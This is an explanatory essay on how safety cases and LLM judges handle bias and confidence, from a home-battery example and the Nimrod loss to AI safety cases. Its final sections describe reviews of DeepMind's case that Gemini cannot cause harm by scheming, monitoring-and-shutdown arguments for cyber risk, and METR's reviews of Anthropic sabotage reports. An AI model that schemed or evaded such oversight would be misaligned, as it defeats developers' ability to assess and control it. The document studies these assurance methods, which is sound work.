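Companies and researchers now use language models to grade other models' answers, which makes it cheap to run the same comparison thousands of times. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had four models decide whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. The models either judged the answer as a whole or broke it into claims and checked each one.

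On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, judging the whole answer was more accurate than checking its claims separately, by 7 to 15 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, checking claims did slightly better, by 0.5 to 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. The ASQA answers that led to errors were correct but incomplete. A judge that checks each claim in such an answer finds nothing wrong, because it doesn't check for missing information. When Zhang had three of the models split the reference text into claims instead and look for each one in the answer, they beat whole-answer judging by 12.5 to 21 points. This method was especially well suited to the task, because the incomplete answers contained about half of what was in the reference. Even so, the result resembles the one for the car that won't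 start, where people overlooked whatever the fault tree left out.

Separate rating did reduce halo in another study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which models marked Portuguese essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a model's five marks after allowing for the essay's quality and the model's general severity. Asking for each mark in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six models tested. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the main conclusions were the same whether the models judged one criterion at a time or whole lists of criteria.

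These results apply to people only indirectly. A new request to a model doesn't contain its previous rating unless somebody includes it, whereas a person who has just admired a battery's cells cannot forget them before judging the casing. The experiments therefore separated the ratings more completely than one human judge could, and something like a halo effect still remained.

### One impression behind several ratings

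Separate requests cannot remove all of the halo effect, because the model still reads the same essay each time. An elegant opening paragraph could raise the mark for grammar in one request and the mark for argument in the next. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in models that favour their own writing. Familiar formatting may raise the scores for accuracy, depth and clarity together. The researchers had models choose the better of two answers on each of five dimensions, then took a majority vote. The models' preference for their own answers fell by only 31.5% on average.

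The cost of a shared impression is easy to calculate for an average. If each of m ratings has an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

Var(average) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Suppose the battery buyer's five ratings each have an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is 0.45 points. If a shared impression gives the errors a correlation of 0.31, the figure Sunkavalli found when models gave all their marks together, it rises to 0.67. With his figure for separate requests, 0.16, it is 0.57. Asking 20 questions instead of five, with the correlation still at 0.31, would reduce it only to 0.59, so halving the correlation helps slightly more than quadrupling the number of questions.

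The information each judge has therefore matters more than the number of boxes on the form. Wang and colleagues give the example of orchestras that screened musicians from the judges at auditions. Some made limited progress in hiring women until someone noticed that the judges could hear high heels on the wooden floor. The orchestras put down carpet and, in this account, invited more women to join, though statisticians have questioned the strength of the evidence on blind auditions. A buyer could similarly tape over the brand name on a charging unit before giving it to the electrician, but this would not hide the maker if the electrician recognised the shape of the plug.

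## How does a safety case split the claim that a system is safe?

A safety case has to state the reasons for judging a system safe and show how they lead to that conclusion. When an electrician gives a charging unit a 2, the buyer doesn't learn the reasons for the mark. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) quotes a standard that requires the argument in a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

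*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that when the law prescribed specific precautions, companies complied without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. A company that has to write a safety case must identify its own hazards and justify its controls. Operators of oil platforms and railways now write safety cases, as do some makers of cars, military equipment and medical devices.

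### The parts of a case

A safety case organizes claims in a tree. An argument step explains why one or more subclaims support the claim above them, and evidence such as a test report supports the lowest claims.

Engineers usually draw the tree in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation, a claim is called a goal, an argument step is called a strategy, and a reference to evidence is called a solution. Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses the terms in its name. Goal Structuring Notation also has symbols for context, such as the conditions of use, and for assumptions, which the author leaves unsupported. Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, suggests that an assumption can mark an issue that someone else is responsible for.

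In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish deductive steps, in which the claim must be true if the subclaims are, from inductive steps, in which the subclaims only make it more likely. They want authors to use deductive steps wherever possible, because any gap in the reasoning then has to appear as a claim that someone can challenge. A deductive step often needs a side claim stating the conditions under which it works. For example, an author who argues that a system is safe by dealing with each hazard in a list needs a side claim that the list is complete.

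### A case for the home battery

Suppose the battery's manufacturer writes a safety case. The top claim is that the unit has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a house fire in ten years of ordinary use. The context is an indoor garage wall at temperatures between 0 and 40 °C. The manufacturer assumes that the house's wiring is sound, since the electrical inspector is responsible for checking it. Each subclaim limits the chance of fire from one cause, and the limits match the buyer's earlier estimates.

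| Cause of fire | Highest chance over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1 in 10,000 | Failure records and fire tests |
| Charging control | 1 in 20,000 | Tests with broken sensors |
| Casing | 1 in 50,000 | Water and impact tests |
| Installation | 1 in 2,000 | Inspections of finished work |
| Anything else | 1 in 10,000 | Hazard analysis and fire-service reports |

The argument step adds the five limits, which again gives about 1 in 1,300. If all the subclaims are true, the actual total cannot be higher than this sum, even if the causes are related. The side claim is that every fire the battery could start comes under one of the five headings. Fires that need two faults at once belong under "anything else", where an analyst could easily forget them.

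The subclaim about cells depends on two pieces of evidence. The manufacturer's records show that a cell catches fire in 1 of 2,000 units over ten years. Technicians also set fire to one cell in each of 20 packs, and the fire never spread. If fires spread more than 14% of the time, the chance of seeing no spread in 20 tests would be below 5%. Multiplying 1 in 2,000 by 14% gives about 1 in 14,000, which is within the limit.

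A reviewer then notices that the technicians tested last year's packs, and that the cells in the new model are closer together. This objection is a defeater, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds: a rebutting defeater challenges a claim directly, an undermining one challenges the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting one challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. The reviewer's objection is undercutting, because even if the technicians tested last year's packs flawlessly, the results may not apply to the new model.

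Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example, in which engineers had checked a testing method only against an earlier version of the system. They recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

If the old packs would have passed whether or not the new ones are safe, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is zero. An assessor who already trusted the manufacturer might still be very confident in the claim, but the tests would have added nothing to that confidence.

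Until someone resolves the defeater, neither the subclaim about the cells nor the top claim has adequate support. The manufacturer tests 20 new packs, and the fire spreads in three of them. The manufacturer then fits a barrier between the cells and tests 20 more packs, and no fire spreads. If fire spreads 1% of the time in a good pack and 14% in a bad one, the chance of 20 clean tests is 82% for good packs and 5% for bad ones, so the weight of this evidence is about 0.89. The author replaces the old evidence and records both the defeater and the answer to it, so that anyone with the same doubt can check how the manufacturer resolved it.

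This case still relies on judgments that no argument supports. The author chose the five headings, and someone who had never thought about installers could have drawn an equally neat tree that left installers out. An assessor also has to accept that a cell heated in a laboratory behaves like a faulty cell in a garage, or ask for another subclaim to support this, which somebody must accept in turn.

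### Carrying confidence up the tree

Someone who is 90% confident in the battery's top claim thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk of fire is above 1 in 1,000. This is different from expecting a 10% chance of fire.

If doubt is 1 minus confidence, and the top claim needs every subclaim, then

doubt in the top claim ≤ sum of the doubts in the subclaims.

Ten subclaims, each held with 99% confidence, therefore guarantee only 90% confidence in the top claim. This is the worst case, where no two subclaims would be false together. If the doubts are independent, confidence rises only to 90.4% (0.99¹⁰). If all ten subclaims would be false in exactly the same circumstances, it is 99%. These figures hold only if the argument step is certain. A 5% doubt about that step lowers the guaranteed minimum from 90% to 85%.

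Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that shows why such doubts matter:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the confidence that the case is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the battery's fire risk is 1 in 1,000 if the case is correct and 1 in 50 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, the overall risk is 0.0029, or about 1 in 345. More than two thirds of that comes from the chance that the case is wrong, so a better barrier between the cells might reduce the risk less than a second look at the argument.

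Adding up the doubts about the subclaims is only one possible rule for recombining them. Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven rules to three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All needed, each more likely if the earlier ones hold | Multiply the conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
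| Each covers an equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the concerns | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| They address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| They address the same concerns independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Multiplying doubts suits two independent tests of the same cells, because the claim loses its support only if both tests are misleading. Multiplying doubts about the cells and the installer would be a serious mistake, because excellent cells do not make up for bad wiring. If the top claim is that all three subclaims are true, confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim.

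An average can exceed that limit, and it also depends on how finely the author divides the case. Graydon and Holloway illustrate one objection with two subclaims held at 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. If the author divides the stronger one into ten, each still held at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived, because a natural division leaves little room for such choices and confidence in each smaller part should differ from confidence in the original claim. But an author who wanted a higher score would have a reason to divide the strong subclaims and leave the weak one whole.

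Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding the doubts about individual claims or multiplying the confidences in them, but no longer do so for general use. Both methods give very low figures for large cases and largely ignore the structure of the argument. A more thorough case can score lower than a careless one because it contains more claims. If an assessor replaces one claim held at 99% with ten smaller ones, they need about 99.9% confidence in each to keep the total at 99%. Few people can tell 99% from 99.9% by intuition, so the total may depend mostly on how assessors round.

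### Other ways to represent doubt

A Bayesian network can represent connections that a tree leaves out. The assessor draws an arrow from each uncertain factor to whatever depends on it and supplies the conditional probabilities. Suppose one laboratory tested both the battery's cells and its charging control. In a tree, the two test reports might look like unrelated evidence. Suppose also that the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the laboratory is competent. If it is, each subclaim has an independent 99% chance of being true, and if not, 70%. Confidence that both are true is then 93%, and it falls to 49% if the assessor learns that the laboratory is incompetent.

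Software cannot derive such a network from the tree, because the tree does not contain the dependencies. The analyst has to think of them, and often has to guess the probabilities too. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the numbers in their example, but believe that varying them can show where a case is weak.

A second family uses belief functions, from a theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. In an example from Guiochet and colleagues, someone judging whether an indicator light is on assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off", which represents ignorance. An assessor who has never seen a report on the battery's casing can put all the weight on "don't know", while one who has seen half the casings leak can put substantial weight on "unsafe". If both assessors just wrote "50%", readers couldn't see that difference.

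Guiochet and colleagues simplify the theory by setting disbelief to zero, because they assume that nothing in the finished case is false. Their version therefore cannot represent the leaking casings. Bloomfield and Rushby think belief functions are plausible for evaluating evidence but a poor fit for the logical steps above it. Researchers also disagree about how to combine beliefs from several sources, and different rules can give different answers.

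A simpler approach is to count defeaters. If reviewers have found ten and resolved seven, the score is 7 out of 10. This is useful for tracking unfinished work, but it doesn't mean 70% confidence, because one unresolved defeater may matter more than the other nine. If a careful reviewer finds an eleventh, the score falls to 7 out of 11 even though the battery is no more dangerous.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, assessors calculate confidence only after examining the argument. They first check whether the conclusion follows from the subclaims and whether the evidence is strong enough. They then search for defeaters, partly to counter confirmation bias, and must resolve each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. They must also consider how minor doubts add up, since ten unexplained software warnings might be acceptable but a hundred might not. They use the confidence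 calculation mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help.

### Testing the calculations

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed ways to calculate confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the published example and then altered it to see whether the answer still made sense.

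They found no worked example they could replicate in two of the proposals, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues. They reproduced the other ten, but in one case their figures did not match the published ones, in another they needed the inventors' own software, and in a third they had to find the settings by trial and error.

Nine of the methods then produced implausible results on altered examples. One example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated two hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Raising the 85% to 99.9% gave 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1%, which means near certainty that the list was incomplete, still gave 86.4%.

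Six methods allowed good evidence about some hazards to hide bad evidence about others. In one example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway supposed that an engineer had entered the wrong premises into a proof about one of them. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. If the author had listed 19 of the other hazards as one, the method's own formula would have given about 0.56 for the same system and the same evidence. (Their report prints a much lower figure, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3.)

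Another method used a questionnaire to judge whether a list of hazards was trustworthy. The questions were whether someone independent had checked the list, whether attendance at the hazard workshops was recorded, and whether information about the attendees' competence was available. Graydon and Holloway imagined two completely incompetent engineers who worked independently and kept excellent records. Their list would get top marks, because the questionnaire covered whether information about competence existed but not the content of that information.

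Only two of the 12 proposals came with tests involving people. In the first, 31 master's students judged simple arguments, and some judged the same argument twice. Their repeated answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a verbal scale, and the proposed method's answers differed from theirs by 0.7 to 1.1. The method agreed with the students almost as well as they agreed with themselves, but the researchers had used the same answers to set its parameters. In the second, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate and the rest were neutral, but this does not show that the method works.

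A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts get similar figures from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until the methods pass such tests, Graydon and Holloway see no justification for relying on them to decide whether to use a critical system.

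Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these failures. It multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side claim, so a nearly worthless list of hazards reduces 90% confidence to 0.09%. They also argue that assessors would have rejected a case with such a weak part at the logical stage. That is a good answer to the extreme examples, but it means assessors must catch the most serious errors by judgment rather than arithmetic. The new method has not yet passed the tests that Graydon and Holloway proposed for the old ones.

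### A case for advanced AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for an inability argument, which claims that an AI model cannot do something dangerous, in this case help people carry out serious cyberattacks. Someone who thinks a model has the ability can argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model would not misuse its abilities (a trustworthiness argument). In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of the time. Models have become much more capable since, so the example is now more useful for its structure than as a description of the leading systems.

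The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

Developers can test a model on conventional attacks but not on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. In Barrett and colleagues' expanded version, one claim is that the developer can notice a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Its subclaims allow one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. A side claim is that these steps follow one another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown subclaim is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and a defeater is that staff might not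 follow it under pressure.

To show how the calculation works, Barrett and colleagues made up probabilities for the evidence and side claims. These implied 48% confidence in detection, 81% in the update and 56% in the shutdown. Multiplying them gives about 22% confidence overall. The corresponding doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts guarantees no minimum confidence above zero. With seven uncertain items in this part of the case, each would need about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be extremely difficult to justify, and a full case would have many more items.

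The 22% is the probability of meeting all three time limits, which is not quite the same as the probability of meeting the seven-day limit. If detection took two days and the update only three, the developer would miss one limit but could still shut the model down in time, so the true confidence could be higher. However, the calculation treats the failures as separate, and an overworked team might be late at every stage.

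When a system relies on monitoring, an assessor also has to estimate how much harm an undetected attack could do in order to decide whether the remaining doubt about detection is acceptable. More arithmetic cannot solve this problem, because the developer chose monitoring for the very reason that nobody knows what the attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit the damage from an unforeseen attack.

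They also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but models can agree on a wrong number just as people can. They found numerical confidence hard to justify but still useful to estimate, because trying to do so can expose missing assumptions and help people decide which defeater to investigate next. Practitioners may be harder to persuade. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had negative views of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

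### Who decides what is safe enough

Graydon and Holloway point out that few of the proposals explain how a confidence figure should lead to a decision. Confidence of 80% could be ample for a garden light but far too low for a reactor. Standards for cars and aircraft software set how rigorous the assurance must be for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for advanced AI, so each developer had to decide how much work was enough.

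Even with a standard, someone has to give a verdict on the whole system. In NCC Group's (2024) slides on Assurance 2.0, the evaluator uses the case and other relevant documents to write a summary report, completing the sentence "I judge the proposed system to be" with a description such as "adequately safe" or "unsafe". This is a global judgment, like the battery buyer's 6, but the evaluator has first examined an argument that other people can examine too. Two evaluators could agree on every number in the battery case, including the overall fire risk of 1 in 345, and still reach opposite verdicts if one pictured a detached garage and the other a garage with a bedroom above it.

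## Have safety cases been shown to reduce bias?

Suppose two groups of reviewers receive the same test reports and inspection records for the home battery, and one group also receives a safety case that argues from this evidence to a conclusion. If safety cases reduce bias, an overall impression, such as one based on the maker's reputation, should have less effect on the verdicts of the group with the safety case.

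No published experiment appears to have tested whether safety cases reduce bias, although one would be easy to design. Researchers could put a famous maker's name on half of the files that participants assess and an unknown maker's on the rest, then add a safety case to half of each. Suppose the famous name raises safety ratings by 0.5 standard deviations without a safety case and by 0.25 with one. The researchers would need about 500 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the safety case eliminated the effect of the name, 125 in each would be enough. Few people assess safety for a living, so most participants would probably have to be engineering students.

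It would also help to plant flaws in the evidence and count how many each group finds, because a reviewer who ignores the maker's name could still trust a neat diagram too much.

### Studies that come close

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently look for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. In the case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, one reviewer flagged 15 flaws and the other 18, but only four were the same.

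In all four flaws that both reviewers marked, the premises did not support the conclusion. Nearly all the flaws of this type came from one inference that the argument repeated. One reviewer stopped marking it after a few instances, while the other marked every one. This makes their disagreement look worse than it was, but they agreed on no other flaws.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. If they search independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the total number is about ab/m, where a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number both found. Here that is 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68. The reviewers found 29 between them, so they may have missed about 39. If both had marked every instance of the repeated inference, the estimated total would have been about 31, so they may have missed only about two.

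In another case, the argument was that European airspace as a whole was safe because each region was safe. It left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions, and both reviewers noticed. They might have found this gap harder to see in separate reports on each region, but they weren't given such reports for comparison.

The two reviewers found the third case, for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, the most convincing. One flagged three flaws and later withdrew one, and the other flagged none. Even this case, which covered the next ten million years, assumed that nobody would disturb the site with technology much more advanced than today's. The reviewers read this case as prose and the other two as diagrams, but three cases are too few to tell whether the format made a difference.

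The evidence for writing safety arguments in symbolic logic, so that a computer can check them, is no better. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers on this idea and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He also doubts that it would have caught the flaws that Greenwell's reviewers found, because a computer checks an argument's form and not its meaning. For example, it would accept the argument that the Desert Bank is next to a river because banks are next to rivers and the Desert Bank is a bank. Graydon suggests several experiments, such as comparing how quickly and how well people understand the same argument in symbols and in ordinary language.

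Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams with icons. But someone who understands every entry in a table can still judge the system by its maker's reputation.

People who read the same evidence can become more confident in opposite conclusions. *Confirmation Bias* (Newell, 2018) describes an experiment in which trainee military officers and peace activists read identical accounts of four serious breakdowns involving nuclear weapons. Eighty percent said the accounts had changed their confidence in the country's ability to manage its arsenal. The trainees mostly became more confident, presumably because none of the breakdowns had ended in disaster, and the activists mostly became less confident. Anyone using these accounts in a safety case would have had to state which inference they were relying on, but the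 experiment did not test whether doing so would have brought the two groups closer together.

### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

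The danger had built up over decades. The Nimrod entered service in 1969 with a duct that carried very hot air from the engines close to parts of the fuel system. Engineers added more hot ducting around 1979 and air-to-air refuelling in the 1980s, which created new ways for fuel to escape. Haddon-Cave concluded that escaping fuel had most likely caught fire when it touched a hot duct.

By then the Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief.

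BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job. The list of hazards included a fire in the part of the aircraft where XV230's fire probably began, but the analysts judged a fuel leak there to be improbable, and the project team accepted the risk as tolerable. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

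Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed. If a design flaw destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 40 years on average, the fleet would still have a 47% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The battery's 20 clean tests scored 0.89 on the measure of weight. Those 30 years would score only 0.36, or 0.24 if we counted only the 20 or so years since engineers added refuelling.

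The Nimrod's safety case resembles a halo effect, because people started with a favourable impression of the whole aircraft and rated its hazards to match. One accident cannot show how often this happens. It also does not show that the Nimrod would have been safer without a safety case, since the fire hazard had existed for decades before anyone wrote one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

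### Arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks making a safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

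Arguing for a conclusion can make people believe it. In one classroom exercise, law students spent 40 minutes or less preparing to argue a mock Supreme Court case, on sides that their teachers had assigned at random. More than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side.

Someone writing a safety case is in a similar position, except that most manufacturers would believe their product was safe even if they wrote nothing. Writing the case might strengthen that belief or expose reasons to doubt it. Leveson's argument is a good reason to expect bias in a safety case, but not to expect more of it than in an ordinary technical report by the same company.

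Some engineers dispute the term "confirmation bias". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 message to an engineers' mailing list, reserves it for a belief that grows stronger because someone acts on it and then experiences the world as if it were true. By that definition, choosing favourable evidence for a safety case is a different mistake, though just as dangerous.

The timing of a safety case may also matter. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that companies treating the case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact, when it is subject to confirmation bias. The Nimrod's safety case came roughly 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

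### Looking for reasons to doubt

The usual reply to Leveson is that authors can look for defeaters. Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, ran an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument (Hobbs 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*). He later cited the experiment as some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias.

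Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that his company prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, it instead asked engineers to record every reason to think the system was unsafe and then tried to eliminate each one. This revealed more than 20 problems that the company had previously missed. Some took time to fix, so the company sent its certifier 13 formal requests with plans for fixing them.

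Before 2018, the company asked programmers whether they followed a certain process, and they said yes. In 2018 it asked whether they could think of any time they had not followed it. Some then said that programmers did not always republish the results of an automatic check after revising their code. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

The change of question is a bit like replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in the mobile banking survey, where people tended to agree with whichever statement they received. But the company could check its engineers' answers, and the new questions had uncovered facts, not just made people more pessimistic. For example, when engineers questioned whether customers always received bug reports on time, an investigation found that the company had sometimes missed its schedule.

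The comparison still comes from one company and has no control group. The engineers may have searched harder in 2018 for other reasons, and Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes. A better test would give two teams the same system, ask only one to look for doubts, and have outsiders count the real problems each found.

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) offers another reply to Leveson. If authors build their argument on hazard analyses, they start with work meant to find dangers. But the Nimrod's safety case included a hazard analysis too, and the analysts still missed the danger because they assumed the aircraft was safe.

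Authors can also ask outsiders to review the case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent and diligent reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that reviewers usually get involved only occasionally and near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want authors to consider the opposite claim at every step, and suggest writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. They also warn that too much caution can fill a case with unnecessary evidence and lead people to reject good systems.

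### What practitioners use and distrust

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments and had an average of 16 years in the field. All 19 had used some form of review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only five described checking whether each step's premises supported its conclusion, as Greenwell's reviewers did. One participant thought that people in the field trust peer review too much.

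People who had used defeaters generally found them valuable but did not know when to stop looking for more. Some worried that readers unfamiliar with the method might unfairly criticize a case that still included resolved defeaters. An author can reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then resolve it, which may make the case look more thoroughly tested than it is.

Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system. Some participants thought that a number with no basis was worse than no number, because people who don't know the method might trust it. Others expected two assessors to enter quite different numbers and saw no way to decide between the numbers.

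Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but Diemert and colleagues had recruited them through their own professional networks, and people who do this work may be inclined to think it useful. Only five mentioned avoiding confirmation bias as a use for it, and only six had used the results to help decide whether to deploy a system. Twelve said they prepared safety cases partly to comply with standards, regulations or contracts. People with that motive may well stop looking for problems once an auditor is satisfied.

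### Safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI have departed from established practice. In older industries, engineers are supposed to start the case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to make the case after they have built a model, arguing that tests have not shown it to be dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

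They are especially worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case simply approves a decision that someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar concern and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established practice, collecting evidence about risks throughout development is a large part of making a safety case.

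But established practice has not been shown to reduce bias either, and it did not prevent the Nimrod disaster. The argument by Feakins and colleagues is stronger against people who recommend AI safety cases because other industries use them successfully. If AI developers leave out most of what those industries do, the industries' success is only weak evidence that safety cases will work for AI.

Outsiders have started to review AI safety cases. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

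*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people that took about four person-months. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that they would not all adopt the same view.

The reviewers disputed DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which it had used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers'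 own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, and deliberate sabotage might be easier or harder to catch. But the CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it.

The reviewers considered DeepMind's tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in actual use. They also wrote three countercases: one against relying on the tests, one against relying on human oversight, and one against relying on evidence about the model without evidence about how DeepMind developed it.

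The objections could be this specific because DeepMind had written down its premises. However, reviewers who set out to find faults will probably find some, and nobody measured how many of the objections were justified. DeepMind could comment on a draft, but the two sides did not exchange several rounds of arguments. The reviewers also tried weighing the evidence with formal measures. They valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the results directly useful.

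### What outsiders can check

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that also argue from evidence to a conclusion about safety. METR has reviewed several of them, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, after reading another unredacted report on sabotage, METR thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly.

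METR was more critical of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its current models automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A reader could notice that omission without any confidential data, much as Greenwell's reviewers noticed the missing handovers between air traffic controllers.

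In its next report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but probably had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the report in November and judged that it understated the speedup.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought most of the acceleration was due to AI.

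Those figures alone do not contradict the August report. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If AI caused 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the rate only to about 1.5. A comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure, because AI was already helping before October 2025. A reader would need more of the evidence behind METR's judgment to decide whether the August report understated the acceleration.

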